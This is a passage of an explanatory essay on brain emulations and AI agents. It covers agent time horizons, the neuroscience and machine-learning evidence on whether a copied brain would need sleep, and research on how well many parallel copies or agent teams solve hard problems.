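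Simple arithmetic gives about the same range. Hanson imagines workaholic emulations that work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. The owner of an ordinary emulation pays for 24 hours of computing to get those 12 hours of work. A spur that ends after its shift needs computing only while it works, so each hour of work costs half as much, or a third as much if the workday is eight hours. As with sleeplessness, the saving is limited, because the most an owner can do is stop paying for idle time.

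When a spur ends, the owner loses what it learned, because the original has no memory of the task and is no better at the next one. A person who handles 500 insurance claims gets quicker and learns to spot the odd ones, whereas 500 spurs would each be handling their first claim since the snapshot. Owners would therefore want to use spurs for work the emulation already does well, and keep a longer-lived copy for work it is still learning.

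Restarting also brings back the handovers. If fresh copies work through a task of 100 subjective hours in ten-hour stints, they need nine handovers. Each new copy thinks exactly as the last one did, so the notes it inherits should be easy to follow, but anything the last copy didn't write down is lost. Like a hospital planning its shifts, the owner has to choose between a tired worker who knows the case and a fresh one who has to rely on notes.

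### How long AI agents can keep going

Trained AI models already work much like this. Every new instance starts from the same saved model, so a model that has been answering questions all night performs as well as one that has just started. But AI agents do get worse as tasks get longer.

The non-profit METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR gives a model many tasks, several times each, and finds out or estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which has this form:

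p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

Here t is the expert's time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. A horizon of 12 hours means that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, though the agent itself may need much less time.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. The second figure was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long many of those would take a person.

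Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added longer tasks in its November update. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

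The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92 hours.

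Longer tasks go wrong more often partly because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in each hour's worth of human work. To have a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, it needs a 98.3% chance of getting through each hour. It would then have a 25% chance of finishing an 80-hour task, and would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 13 hours or less. This is a rough picture, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows how an agent can fail at long tasks without getting any worse from one hour to the next.

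Agents do much worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

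The gap is so wide partly because Naam compares different models. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These estimates are also extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than tested directly by METR. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way.

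METR found the same weakness in tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six leading models on tasks from the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

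The value of running an agent all night depends on the work. If the job is to make a program pass a set of tests, the operator can restart the agent from a clean state after each failure and keep the first version that passes. If the agent spends the night choosing which research project to pursue, it will produce a lot of text that someone must read to find out whether any of it is good.

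## Would a copied brain still need sleep?

A faithful copy of a human brain would probably still need something like sleep, even though it would have no cells to maintain, because part of what sleep does seems to be tied to learning. When someone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, asked whether an uploaded person would have to sleep, Sterlynne (1999) answered in *Re: Query: Sleep* that nobody could be sure without knowing what sleep is for, and suspected that some minds as capable as ours could manage without it.

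Researchers still disagree about what sleep is for, but it is clearly more than rest. Cirelli and Tononi (2017) point out in *The Sleeping Brain* that every carefully studied animal species sleeps, even though a sleeping animal can't feed or watch for predators. Sleep also reverses mental effects of tiredness that the same amount of quiet wakefulness does not. Someone resting their muscles on a sofa can still hear the phone, but someone in deep sleep often doesn't hear it. Cirelli and Tononi think this loss of contact with the world must be essential to whatever sleep does, because otherwise natural selection would have favoured animals that did the same work while awake.

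### Looking after living cells

Brain cells use a lot of energy and produce waste, and one popular theory is that sleep washes this waste away. Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues (2026), in *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans*, describe the proposed route. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, flows into narrow spaces around the arteries. It mixes with the fluid between the cells and carries dissolved waste through the tissue towards the spaces around the veins. Early rodent experiments found that the gaps between cells widen during sleep, which should make it easier to clear waste. *Rest, Repair, Repeat*, a review of sleep and cell repair, puts the increase at 60%.

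Miao, Luo and colleagues at Imperial College London reported the opposite in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* (2024). They injected a fluorescent dye deep into the brains of mice and measured how much of it reached the front of the cortex. They calculated from how fast the dye spreads by itself how much would have arrived if the brain had removed none. In mice given no anaesthetic, 70–80% of that amount was missing when the dye peaked, two to three hours after the injection. Sleeping and anaesthetised mice had removed less.

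Miao and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier results. The earlier researchers had put dye into the fluid outside the brain and found more of it in the tissue of sleeping animals. Faster flow into the brain would produce that result, but so would slower removal of the dye.

Studies of people mostly favour the older view. In one described by Wrzesień and colleagues, a night without sleep slowed the removal of a tracer from several parts of the brain. In a randomised trial of 39 people, morning blood samples contained more amyloid-β and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, after a normal night than after a sleepless one. This would make sense if sleep moves these proteins out of the brain, but their level in the blood also depends on how much the brain produces. The review *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network* warns that the conflicting studies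 used different tracers and measured different things. Miao's dye was a small molecule, and larger ones may behave differently. Sleep probably helps the human brain clear waste, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that this is its main purpose.

Another proposal is that neurons need regular quiet periods for maintenance, as muscles do after hard exercise. If large parts of the brain have to go quiet at the same time, the animal can't stay alert during those periods.

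Neither dispute matters much for an emulation. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers. Updating them a billion times doesn't wear them out, and it produces no waste unless the emulation's designers deliberately include it.

An emulation might still feel sleepy. The brain has mechanisms that deepen sleep after a long time awake and others that follow the time of day, and a faithful copy would include both. An operator who understood these mechanisms well enough might switch them off, which would remove the urge to sleep but would not replace sleep's other functions.

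### Keeping room to learn

That other work may have to do with the synapses. Cirelli and Tononi call sleep "the price we pay for brain plasticity", the brain's ability to change as it learns. Their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis starts from the fact that firing takes much more energy than staying silent, so neurons fire little by default and fire more to signal something important. A neuron deep in the brain gets no direct input from the outside world, but if several of its inputs fire strongly at the same moment, something has probably happened there, and the neuron strengthens those synapses. Over a day of constant learning, many synapses throughout the brain get stronger.

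Synapses can't keep getting stronger for ever. Strong synapses need more energy, proteins and fats. They also make neurons less selective about what they respond to, and once they are near their maximum strength they can't record anything new. According to the hypothesis, the sleeping brain reactivates old and new memories and weakens most synapses. Those that are activated strongly and consistently during sleep keep their strength, so they end up stronger relative to the rest. Cirelli and Tononi argue that an awake brain would do this badly because its current experience would skew which memories it kept, while a sleeping brain can sample all of them.

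To test the idea, their group measured about 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice. Synapses were on average 18% smaller after six to eight hours of sleep than after the same amount of time awake. About 80% shrank, but the largest, which may hold the most stable memories, did not. The difference was similar when the researchers kept mice awake during the day, when they usually sleep, so the time of day doesn't explain it.

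The measurements are good evidence that synapses shrink in sleep, at least in the two areas of cortex the group examined. They don't show what determines whether a given synapse shrinks, or that this shrinking is the purpose of sleep. Cirelli and Tononi acknowledge that most neuroscientists have assumed the brain keeps its synapses in balance while awake and learning.

If the hypothesis is right, an emulation would avoid only some of the problems that sleep solves. It would not run short of proteins, and a strong synapse takes no more memory on a chip than a weak one. But its neurons would still become less selective and its synapses would still reach their maximum strength, because both problems come from the rules by which synapses change. An emulation that copied the brain's rules for learning while awake, but not its rules for changing synapses during sleep, would get steadily worse at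 learning.

### Moving memories into long-term storage

Sleep also seems to help the brain keep what it has learned. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records the details of the day, while the cortex learns slowly and holds general knowledge. During deep sleep the hippocampus replays recent experience to the cortex, which gradually combines it with existing knowledge. *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) cites Wilson and McNaughton's classic 1994 finding that cells in the hippocampus that had tracked an animal's path through a maze repeated the sequence while the animal slept.

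A system that learned everything quickly would risk overwriting old memories, because the same synapses store many memories. Replay lets the cortex rehearse old and new material together. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* uses a model of brain networks to propose how sleep could rearrange synapses so that competing memories interfere less.

The rhythm of sleep also matters for memory. In deep sleep, neurons across the cortex fire together and then fall silent together every few hundred milliseconds, which produces slow waves on a brain recording. Experimenters can control these waves with light in mice with genetically altered neurons. According to *The Roles of Cortical Slow Waves in Synaptic Plasticity and Memory Consolidation*, mice remembered a texture for longer when the waves in two areas of the cortex rose and fell together, and their memory suffered when the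 waves were out of step. So designers might have to reproduce the timing of these waves, not just leave the emulation idle for eight hours.

### A network of springs that needs rest

The need for rest might come from learning itself rather than from anything particular to brains. In *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?*, Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz (2026) looked for this need in a simulated network of 355 springs. Each task was to make a pull on one spring produce a certain tension in another, and the network learned by changing how stiff its springs were.

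Write k for a spring's stiffness and k′ for the stiffness of the rest of the network between the spring's two ends. If something pulls on those ends, the spring carries this share of the load:

f = k / (k + k′)

A spring that carries almost all the load (f near 1) or almost none (f near 0) is of little use for learning, because small changes to its stiffness hardly affect the network. The quantity f(1 − f) limits how much it can contribute. Adding this up over all N springs gives the network's capacity to learn, C. A second sum, P, measures how unequal the shares are, where m is the average share:

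C = Σ f(1 − f) and P = Σ (f − m)²

The shares always add up to the same total, n. When the two sums are added, the terms in f² cancel:

C + P = n − n²/N

The right-hand side stays constant as the network learns, so if learning makes the shares more unequal, the network's capacity to learn anything else falls by exactly that amount. This loss appeared in 50 simulated networks. Fewer of them learned each successive task, although more of them learned the same tasks when those came first.

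To restore the capacity, the researchers weakened springs that carried more than the average share and strengthened those that carried less. How much a spring stretches when small random forces shake the network gives an estimate of its share. But a task also stretches the springs it uses, which makes them seem to carry more than their true share, so repair during a task weakens the springs the network needs. Networks kept learning when they were repaired between tasks, while repair during tasks left every network worse off than no repair.

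Some of the details resemble real sleep. Networks that skipped three rounds of repair later needed extra repair, equal to about three-quarters of what they had missed. Repair also erased some of what the networks had learned, so it did more harm than good when all the tasks were familiar. A mind that did only routine work might therefore have little reason to sleep.

The network only loosely resembles a brain, and a separate program controlled when it rested. Elmeligy and colleagues also write that rest would be unnecessary if repair could go on during work. That could happen if the network could distinguish the strain of a task from the random shaking, or if idle regions were repaired while others worked.

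### What happens to artificial networks without sleep

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran into a similar problem while training spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, to sort images without any examples to learn from. According to the laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* (2020), the networks became unstable after long periods of continuous learning. Almost as a last resort, the team tried feeding them various kinds of random noise. Noise that rose and fell like the brain waves of deep sleep worked best, and the networks became stable again.

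Garrett Kenyon, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Lack of Sleep Could Be a Problem for AIs* that the unstable networks had begun to produce images he compares to hallucinations. Switching such a network off and on again would not help, because that would erase its training. Restarting an emulation from a rested snapshot would likewise erase whatever it had learned since the snapshot.

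Kenyon adds that most AI researchers never see this instability, because their networks are less like brains and a program can adjust the activity of a whole network at once, which no living neuron can do. An emulation's neurons would follow the brain's rules, but the strength of every synapse would be a number in a computer, so an operator could reduce all of them by 18% in a moment. Nobody knows whether this would serve the same purpose as sleep. If Cirelli and Tononi are right that the brain weakens some synapses and spares others, weakening them all equally would be a poor substitute.

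Ordinary AI models have a different problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, to recognise different kinds of relationship in text, a few at a time. In one run, it answered 97.5% of questions on the first set correctly, but none of them after it had learned the second set. Spiking networks forget too. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a network's score on its first task fell to the level of guessing after it learned a second, and phases of simulated sleep prevented this.

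In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a network's lost memories without showing it any old examples. After each task, they stopped giving it new data and fed it noise that matched past images only in the average brightness of each pixel. They strengthened a connection when both its neurons fired in sequence, and weakened it when the receiving neuron fired but the sending one didn't. Because the connections still held traces of the old tasks, the noise set off patterns of activity from those tasks.

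*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a larger test with 1,000 kinds of image, in 50 batches of 20. Here "sleep" meant reviewing stored examples. The table compares both sets of results with those of networks that saw everything at once. The scores for this test cover only the five oldest batches, and its two rows differ in which ready-made vision model processed the images.

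| Test | No sleep | With sleep | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadros and colleagues, handwritten digits | 19% | 48% | 98% |
| Tadros and colleagues, small photographs | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 1,000 kinds of image, DINOv2 | 65.8% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 kinds of image, I-JEPA | 25.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% |

Sleep helped in every row, but it came close to the ideal only when the network could go back over real examples. Some methods prevent forgetting without a sleep phase. One that Tadros and colleagues tested, which limits how new learning can change the network, scored 77% on the digits.

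Kim and Choi combine such limits with a brief offline phase. After each task, their program goes through its examples once more and records which input patterns the network relied on. During later tasks, it restricts changes that would disturb the response to those patterns. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 77% after all eight sets, compared with 38% for ordinary training.

Language models in everyday use avoid the problem because they mostly don't learn. Behrouz and colleagues compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before an injury but can't form new memories. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in the current conversation, but it retains nothing from the conversation afterward.

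Their proposed remedy has two stages, and the model receives no outside data in either. In the first, a program adds new parameters to the model and trains them to reproduce what it could do with its short-term memory intact. The old long-term parameters stay fixed, so the new knowledge can't overwrite them. In the second stage, which they call dreaming, the model writes practice material for itself and learns to produce more of the kind that improves its performance. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that used the first stage did better than the alternatives at learning new categories of text one after another. This is encouraging, but learning to sort text is much simpler than absorbing the experience a working mind would collect in a year.

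### Can a mind learn without stopping?

None of these experiments shows that the work of sleep has to happen offline. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) built a small network that replays old memories while it processes new images. Each image activates only a tenth of the units in each hidden layer (the layers between input and output), which leaves the rest free for replay.

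The method relies on simple arithmetic. Let aⱼ be the activity of unit j, and suppose replay changes the strength of its connection to unit i by Δwᵢⱼ. The total input to unit i then changes by:

Δzᵢ = Σ Δwᵢⱼ aⱼ

If replay changes only connections from silent units, where aⱼ is zero, every term is zero and the hidden layers' response doesn't change. Replay can also change connections into a silent unit, provided that the unit stays silent. To free more of the network, the program keeps units that have just fired silent in the next round. The final layer must remain changeable, so replay altered the network's answer for about 0.3% of the images it was processing.

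The network learned ten handwritten digits, two at a time, and could store 1,000 old images. When it replayed old images as it learned, it scored 91.6% with no offline phase. Adding an offline phase raised the score by only 0.8 points, and the best schedule that relied on offline phases alone scored about 89%. Between offline phases, the networks that relied on them correctly identified 87.6% of incoming images, against 97.7% for the network that replayed as it learned, because they hadn't yet repaired the damage from the latest task.

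Continuous replay took more computing, with training lasting 8.8 minutes, compared with 1.4 minutes with offline nights and one minute without replay, although the program could be more efficient. The results on small colour photographs were weaker, and two standard methods that mix old examples with new ones scored two to three points higher. One of them also matched the new method on the digits. Those methods don't need an offline phase either, so the case for continuous learning doesn't depend on this design.

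Some evidence suggests that a living brain can do the same. Certain birds and marine mammals sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays awake. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, kept mice awake for five hours. In the last half hour, while the mice were still awake, they used light to make neurons on one side of the cortex switch on and off as they do in deep sleep. When the mice later slept, that side had weaker slow waves, a sign that it needed less sleep. In other mice, the side with the induced rhythm also had lower levels of a receptor that reflects the strength of synapses. Reducing the neurons' firing by a similar amount, but steadily, did not reduce the need for sleep.

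The team also let mice explore a floor with one texture and tested a day later whether they noticed a new one. Mice kept awake for an hour after the first visit did worse than mice allowed to sleep. Mice that stayed awake but had the sleep-like rhythm on both sides did as well as those that slept. The groups were small, with 8 to 13 mice each, and Tononi and Cirelli are among the researchers, so another laboratory should repeat the work.

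The mice and Zhang's network both fit an exception that Elmeligy and colleagues allowed for, in which one part of a system recovers while another works. An emulation's operator could in principle do this far more precisely than an animal can, by choosing which simulated neurons to rest at any moment. The network shows that the approach can work on a computer, but it has fewer than 800 hidden units, while a human brain has 86 billion neurons. The network was also designed for this purpose, whereas an emulation would start with the brain's own wiring and learning rules.

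The tests are also short, ending after a few dozen tasks at most, so they don't show whether a mind could learn continuously for a year and stay sane. An emulation running 100 times faster than a human brain would go through that year in less than four days. We can be fairly confident that a mind that keeps learning needs some way to protect old knowledge and make room for new, since networks of very different kinds fail without one. But we can only guess whether a copied human brain could do all of this while awake.

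### Working and learning at the same time

A mind that doesn't learn doesn't need sleep, because nothing in it changes. Today's AI models come close to this, but a model with fixed parameters is no more skilled after a million conversations than after the first, even if it keeps notes. An emulation that didn't learn would lose more, because it would form no lasting memories at all, like the fly models that can't learn. It is therefore harder than it sounds for a mind to go without sleep and still improve with experience.

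One way to combine them is to consolidate memories while the mind works. In Kim and Choi's method, each training step takes 25–33% more computer time than usual, and a short offline phase follows every task. If a copied brain could do something similar, an owner who already pays tens of thousands of dollars an hour could afford it. Continuous replay at the rate of Zhang's unoptimised program would cost far more.

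An emulation could also sleep on other hardware. After it has worked for 16 hours, its operator could start a copy on a second set of chips and let the copy sleep for eight hours while the original keeps working. The copy would then be rested but have no memory of the original's work during those hours, and the original would still be tired. To continue with a rested mind, the operator would have to give up eight hours of learning or merge two sets of altered synapses, which nobody knows how to do. This is easier with trained AI, because developers can train the next version elsewhere while the current model stays in service unchanged. The service never stops, although new learning arrives only with each new version.

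A copied brain that needs sleep could sleep faster than a human does. An emulation that talks to people all day may have to think at close to human speed, but while asleep it can run as fast as its chips allow. At a speed-up of five, an eight-hour night after a 16-hour day at human speed would take up about 9% of the emulation's clock time and cost $64,000 in computing. To fit the night into less than a second, about the pause between two sentences of a conversation, the speed-up would have to exceed 28,800, which is far beyond any existing hardware.

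## Do many copies solve hard problems faster than one?

Many copies can solve some hard problems much faster than one, but the speedup depends more on the problem than on the number of copies. The copies can split a problem into parts and work on them at the same time, or each copy can attempt the whole problem and the owner can keep the best result.

### Dividing the work

Most jobs contain some steps that copies can share out and others that have to happen in order. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what this means for a machine with many processors, and Sotala applies the same rule to digital minds. If n copies can share a fraction f of a job, they finish it G times as fast as one copy, where:

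G = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a job would take one copy 100 hours, and copies could share 95 of those hours, 10,000 copies would finish the shared work in 34 seconds. The other five hours of work can't be shared, so the group would finish the whole job only about 20 times as fast as one copy. Nineteen copies would already finish it ten times as fast.

| Copies | Half the job can be shared | 95% can be shared | 99% can be shared |
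|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times as fast | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 99.0 |

These figures assume that the job stays the same size. Sotala also cites a 1988 reply by John Gustafson, who noted that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that processors can share most of the extra work. If the 10,000 copies in the example worked for the full 100 hours, they could spend five hours on the steps that must happen in order and 95 hours each on the rest, which is 950,000 hours of shared work. They couldn't write a report on a company's accounts much sooner than 1,000 copies could, but they could read ten times as many documents for it.

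Amdahl's law also leaves out the time workers lose dealing with one another. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured this with teams of one to five AI agents. They tested three models, with every agent in a team running the same one. Each team had to write a program in 20 parts. In some versions nearly all the parts were independent, and in others 16 depended on one another.

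When the researchers decided in advance which agent would write which part, the results roughly followed Amdahl's law. Teams gained most on the independent parts, though usually less than the law's upper limit. When most parts depended on others, teams averaged only 1.13 times the speed of a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

When the agents had to divide up the work themselves, the typical team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. They rewrote parts that a teammate had finished, or started a part before anyone had written the one it relied on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Letting agents choose did help when one of them was slow, because another could pick up its work.

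Such problems could get much worse in a large group if every agent has to talk to every other agent. Five agents form 10 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. A coordinator reduces the number of conversations to one per agent, but then every agent may have to wait for the coordinator.

### Repeating the attempt

If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

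1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%. A single mind making the attempts in turn would have the same chance, but if each attempt takes a day, it would need nearly three years to make 1,000 of them, while 1,000 copies could make them all in one day. This kind of work divides almost perfectly among the copies because no attempt has to wait for another.

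Identical copies have the same blind spots, so their attempts aren't independent, and there may be problems that no number of copies could solve, despite what the formula seems to imply. If an operator started 1,000 copies from one snapshot, gave them identical input and allowed no randomness, they would all do exactly the same thing. AI models choose their words partly at random, and an emulation could include random noise like the brain's own, so real copies would vary. But they would still know the same facts, and an idea that would never occur to one would probably not occur to the others.

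Suppose a mind has a 1% chance per attempt of solving one of ten problems and no chance of solving the other nine. Its average chance per attempt across all ten is one in a thousand. If someone picks one of the ten at random and sets 1,000 copies to work on it, they have a 10% chance of solving it, and a million copies would do no better. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be 63% if every problem had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved on each attempt.

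Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent minds a team of N copies is worth. They borrow a formula that statisticians use when the members of a sample resemble one another:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the copies' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays constant as the team grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, for example, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

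The researchers tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running small models that anyone can download. On a hard multiple-choice test, agreement between copies of one model was about 0.97 before they communicated. After debating the questions, 30 copies produced no more variety in their answers than one copy. On a set of mathematical word problems, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 once the copies had read each other's answers. By the researchers' measure of variety, 30 copies that debated were equivalent to fewer than two independent agents, while 30 that didn't see each other's work were equivalent to about six.

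As a control, Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed some agents answers to unrelated questions and asked them to reconsider their own answers. On the maths problems, these agents did about as well as agents that had reread their own answers, and debate added at most three percentage points. Most of the benefit that people credit to discussion among copies therefore seems to come from thinking again, which a single mind can do alone.

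Only mixing different models in one team raised the ceiling. An owner with a single emulated engineer to copy can't do that directly, but could have some copies study chemistry and others study law before bringing them together. The training would take time, and the copies would still share the engineer's original habits of thought. The ceiling may also be higher on long, open-ended tasks than on a test with four possible answers, where even independent experts will often agree.

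Agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right. A patient has good reason to believe a diagnosis that ten independent doctors agree on, but the same diagnosis from ten copies of one doctor is little more than one opinion.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer when it turns up. If 1,000 attempts produce one correct answer, and the person checking them wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, about ten wrong answers will get through along with the right one. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but nothing similar exists for a business plan.

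### How well do teams of AI agents do?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations, using nine models and four ways of organising a team, and gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computing.

Teams did best at financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions about a company at the same time. A team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, which was 81% higher than a single agent's 34.9%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, all four kinds of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. When the task was to craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the supplies (which every agent could already see), and a third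 crafted the wall.

Adding agents tended to lower scores when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Single agents are now much better than the ones in this experiment, so they will exceed that level on many more kinds of task. But 45% is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains less than 40% of the variation in scores.

In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues found that teams failed at 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. They also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately with nobody checking their results, and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These larger figures are a less direct measure, because they estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate created rather than counting wrong answers.

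Each team shared a fixed amount of computing, so every member had fewer steps in which to work. This is a fair test of whether a team is a good use of that computing. Someone with computing to spare would want to know what happens as they add more copies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with up to 100 agents at a time in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*.

They chose 12 tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip or finding a way to attack a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The researchers tried three ways of using 100 agents:

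- **100 separate agents.** The best score rose quickly and then levelled off. On every task, 20 agents achieved at least 60% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.
- **One team of 100.** Members shared their findings on a forum. Larger teams did better up to a point, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.
- **Ten separate teams of ten.** These beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 by 8–30% on all four tasks.

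The difference was greatest on a task that required turning a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the best score that N attempts are likely to produce:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The average score of one attempt is μ, and σ measures how much scores vary. Working in a team raised the average because agents could build on each other's discoveries. Keeping the teams apart preserved some variety, so it was worth running several and choosing the best. The last term grows very slowly with the number of attempts, N, increasing by only about 40% when N goes from 100 to 10,000.

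Judging by the forum posts, the largest teams may have done badly because agents copied whatever was working. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team catch up with its best member, but it can also lead 100 agents to drop their other ideas and pursue the same one. Their forum's index may also have handicapped the large teams, because it listed only new and unread posts. The evidence is limited, since the researchers ran each large size only one to five times. Still, *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested much smaller teams that kept a memory of past tasks, and larger teams sometimes did worse there too. With one model, three agents did better than five, and with another, five overtook seven after about the fifth task.

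Managers helped in some of these experiments and hurt in others. Mieczkowski's teams did better when someone assigned the work in advance, and in Kim's financial tasks the best teams had a coordinator. But when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of nine others, the teams did worse than agents working separately on all three tasks reported. The nine had to wait for the manager and could share what they learned only through it. The results probably differ because a manager can divide up a job with known parts but can't predict which of many approaches to an unsolved problem will work.

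A team of weaker agents can sometimes replace a stronger one. Wang's agents ran on a fairly small model, and a team of ten cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. On a budget equal to the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, teams of the small model did better than GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The best-known success for a large group of copies came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that, in these equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the result shows where the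 equations stop describing reality.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes fluids always behave well, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer a related question about fluids without friction, which the Euler equations describe. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

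The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

If 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, they would put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper limit, because many of the agents joined after the work began. If the group reached its full size only after the Euler result, and the Euler agents started with the rest, all 10,000 worked together for at most about 38 hours. That reduces the total to 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years. Both totals also count an agent's hour as equal to a person's, and include time spent on ideas that failed or that other agents had already tried.

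The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Even in a group of 10,000, the agents seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on conversation. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar run. If the agents really did 440 years of work, that is about $34,000 for each year.

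Nobody knows how much the number of agents contributed to the success, because OpenAI hasn't reported how one agent, or 100, would have done on the same problem in the same time. The agents also ran on a new model considerably stronger than anything the company had released, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version partway through. The Euler result took at most 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the ceiling for Navier–Stokes, so thousands of agents aren't always necessary.

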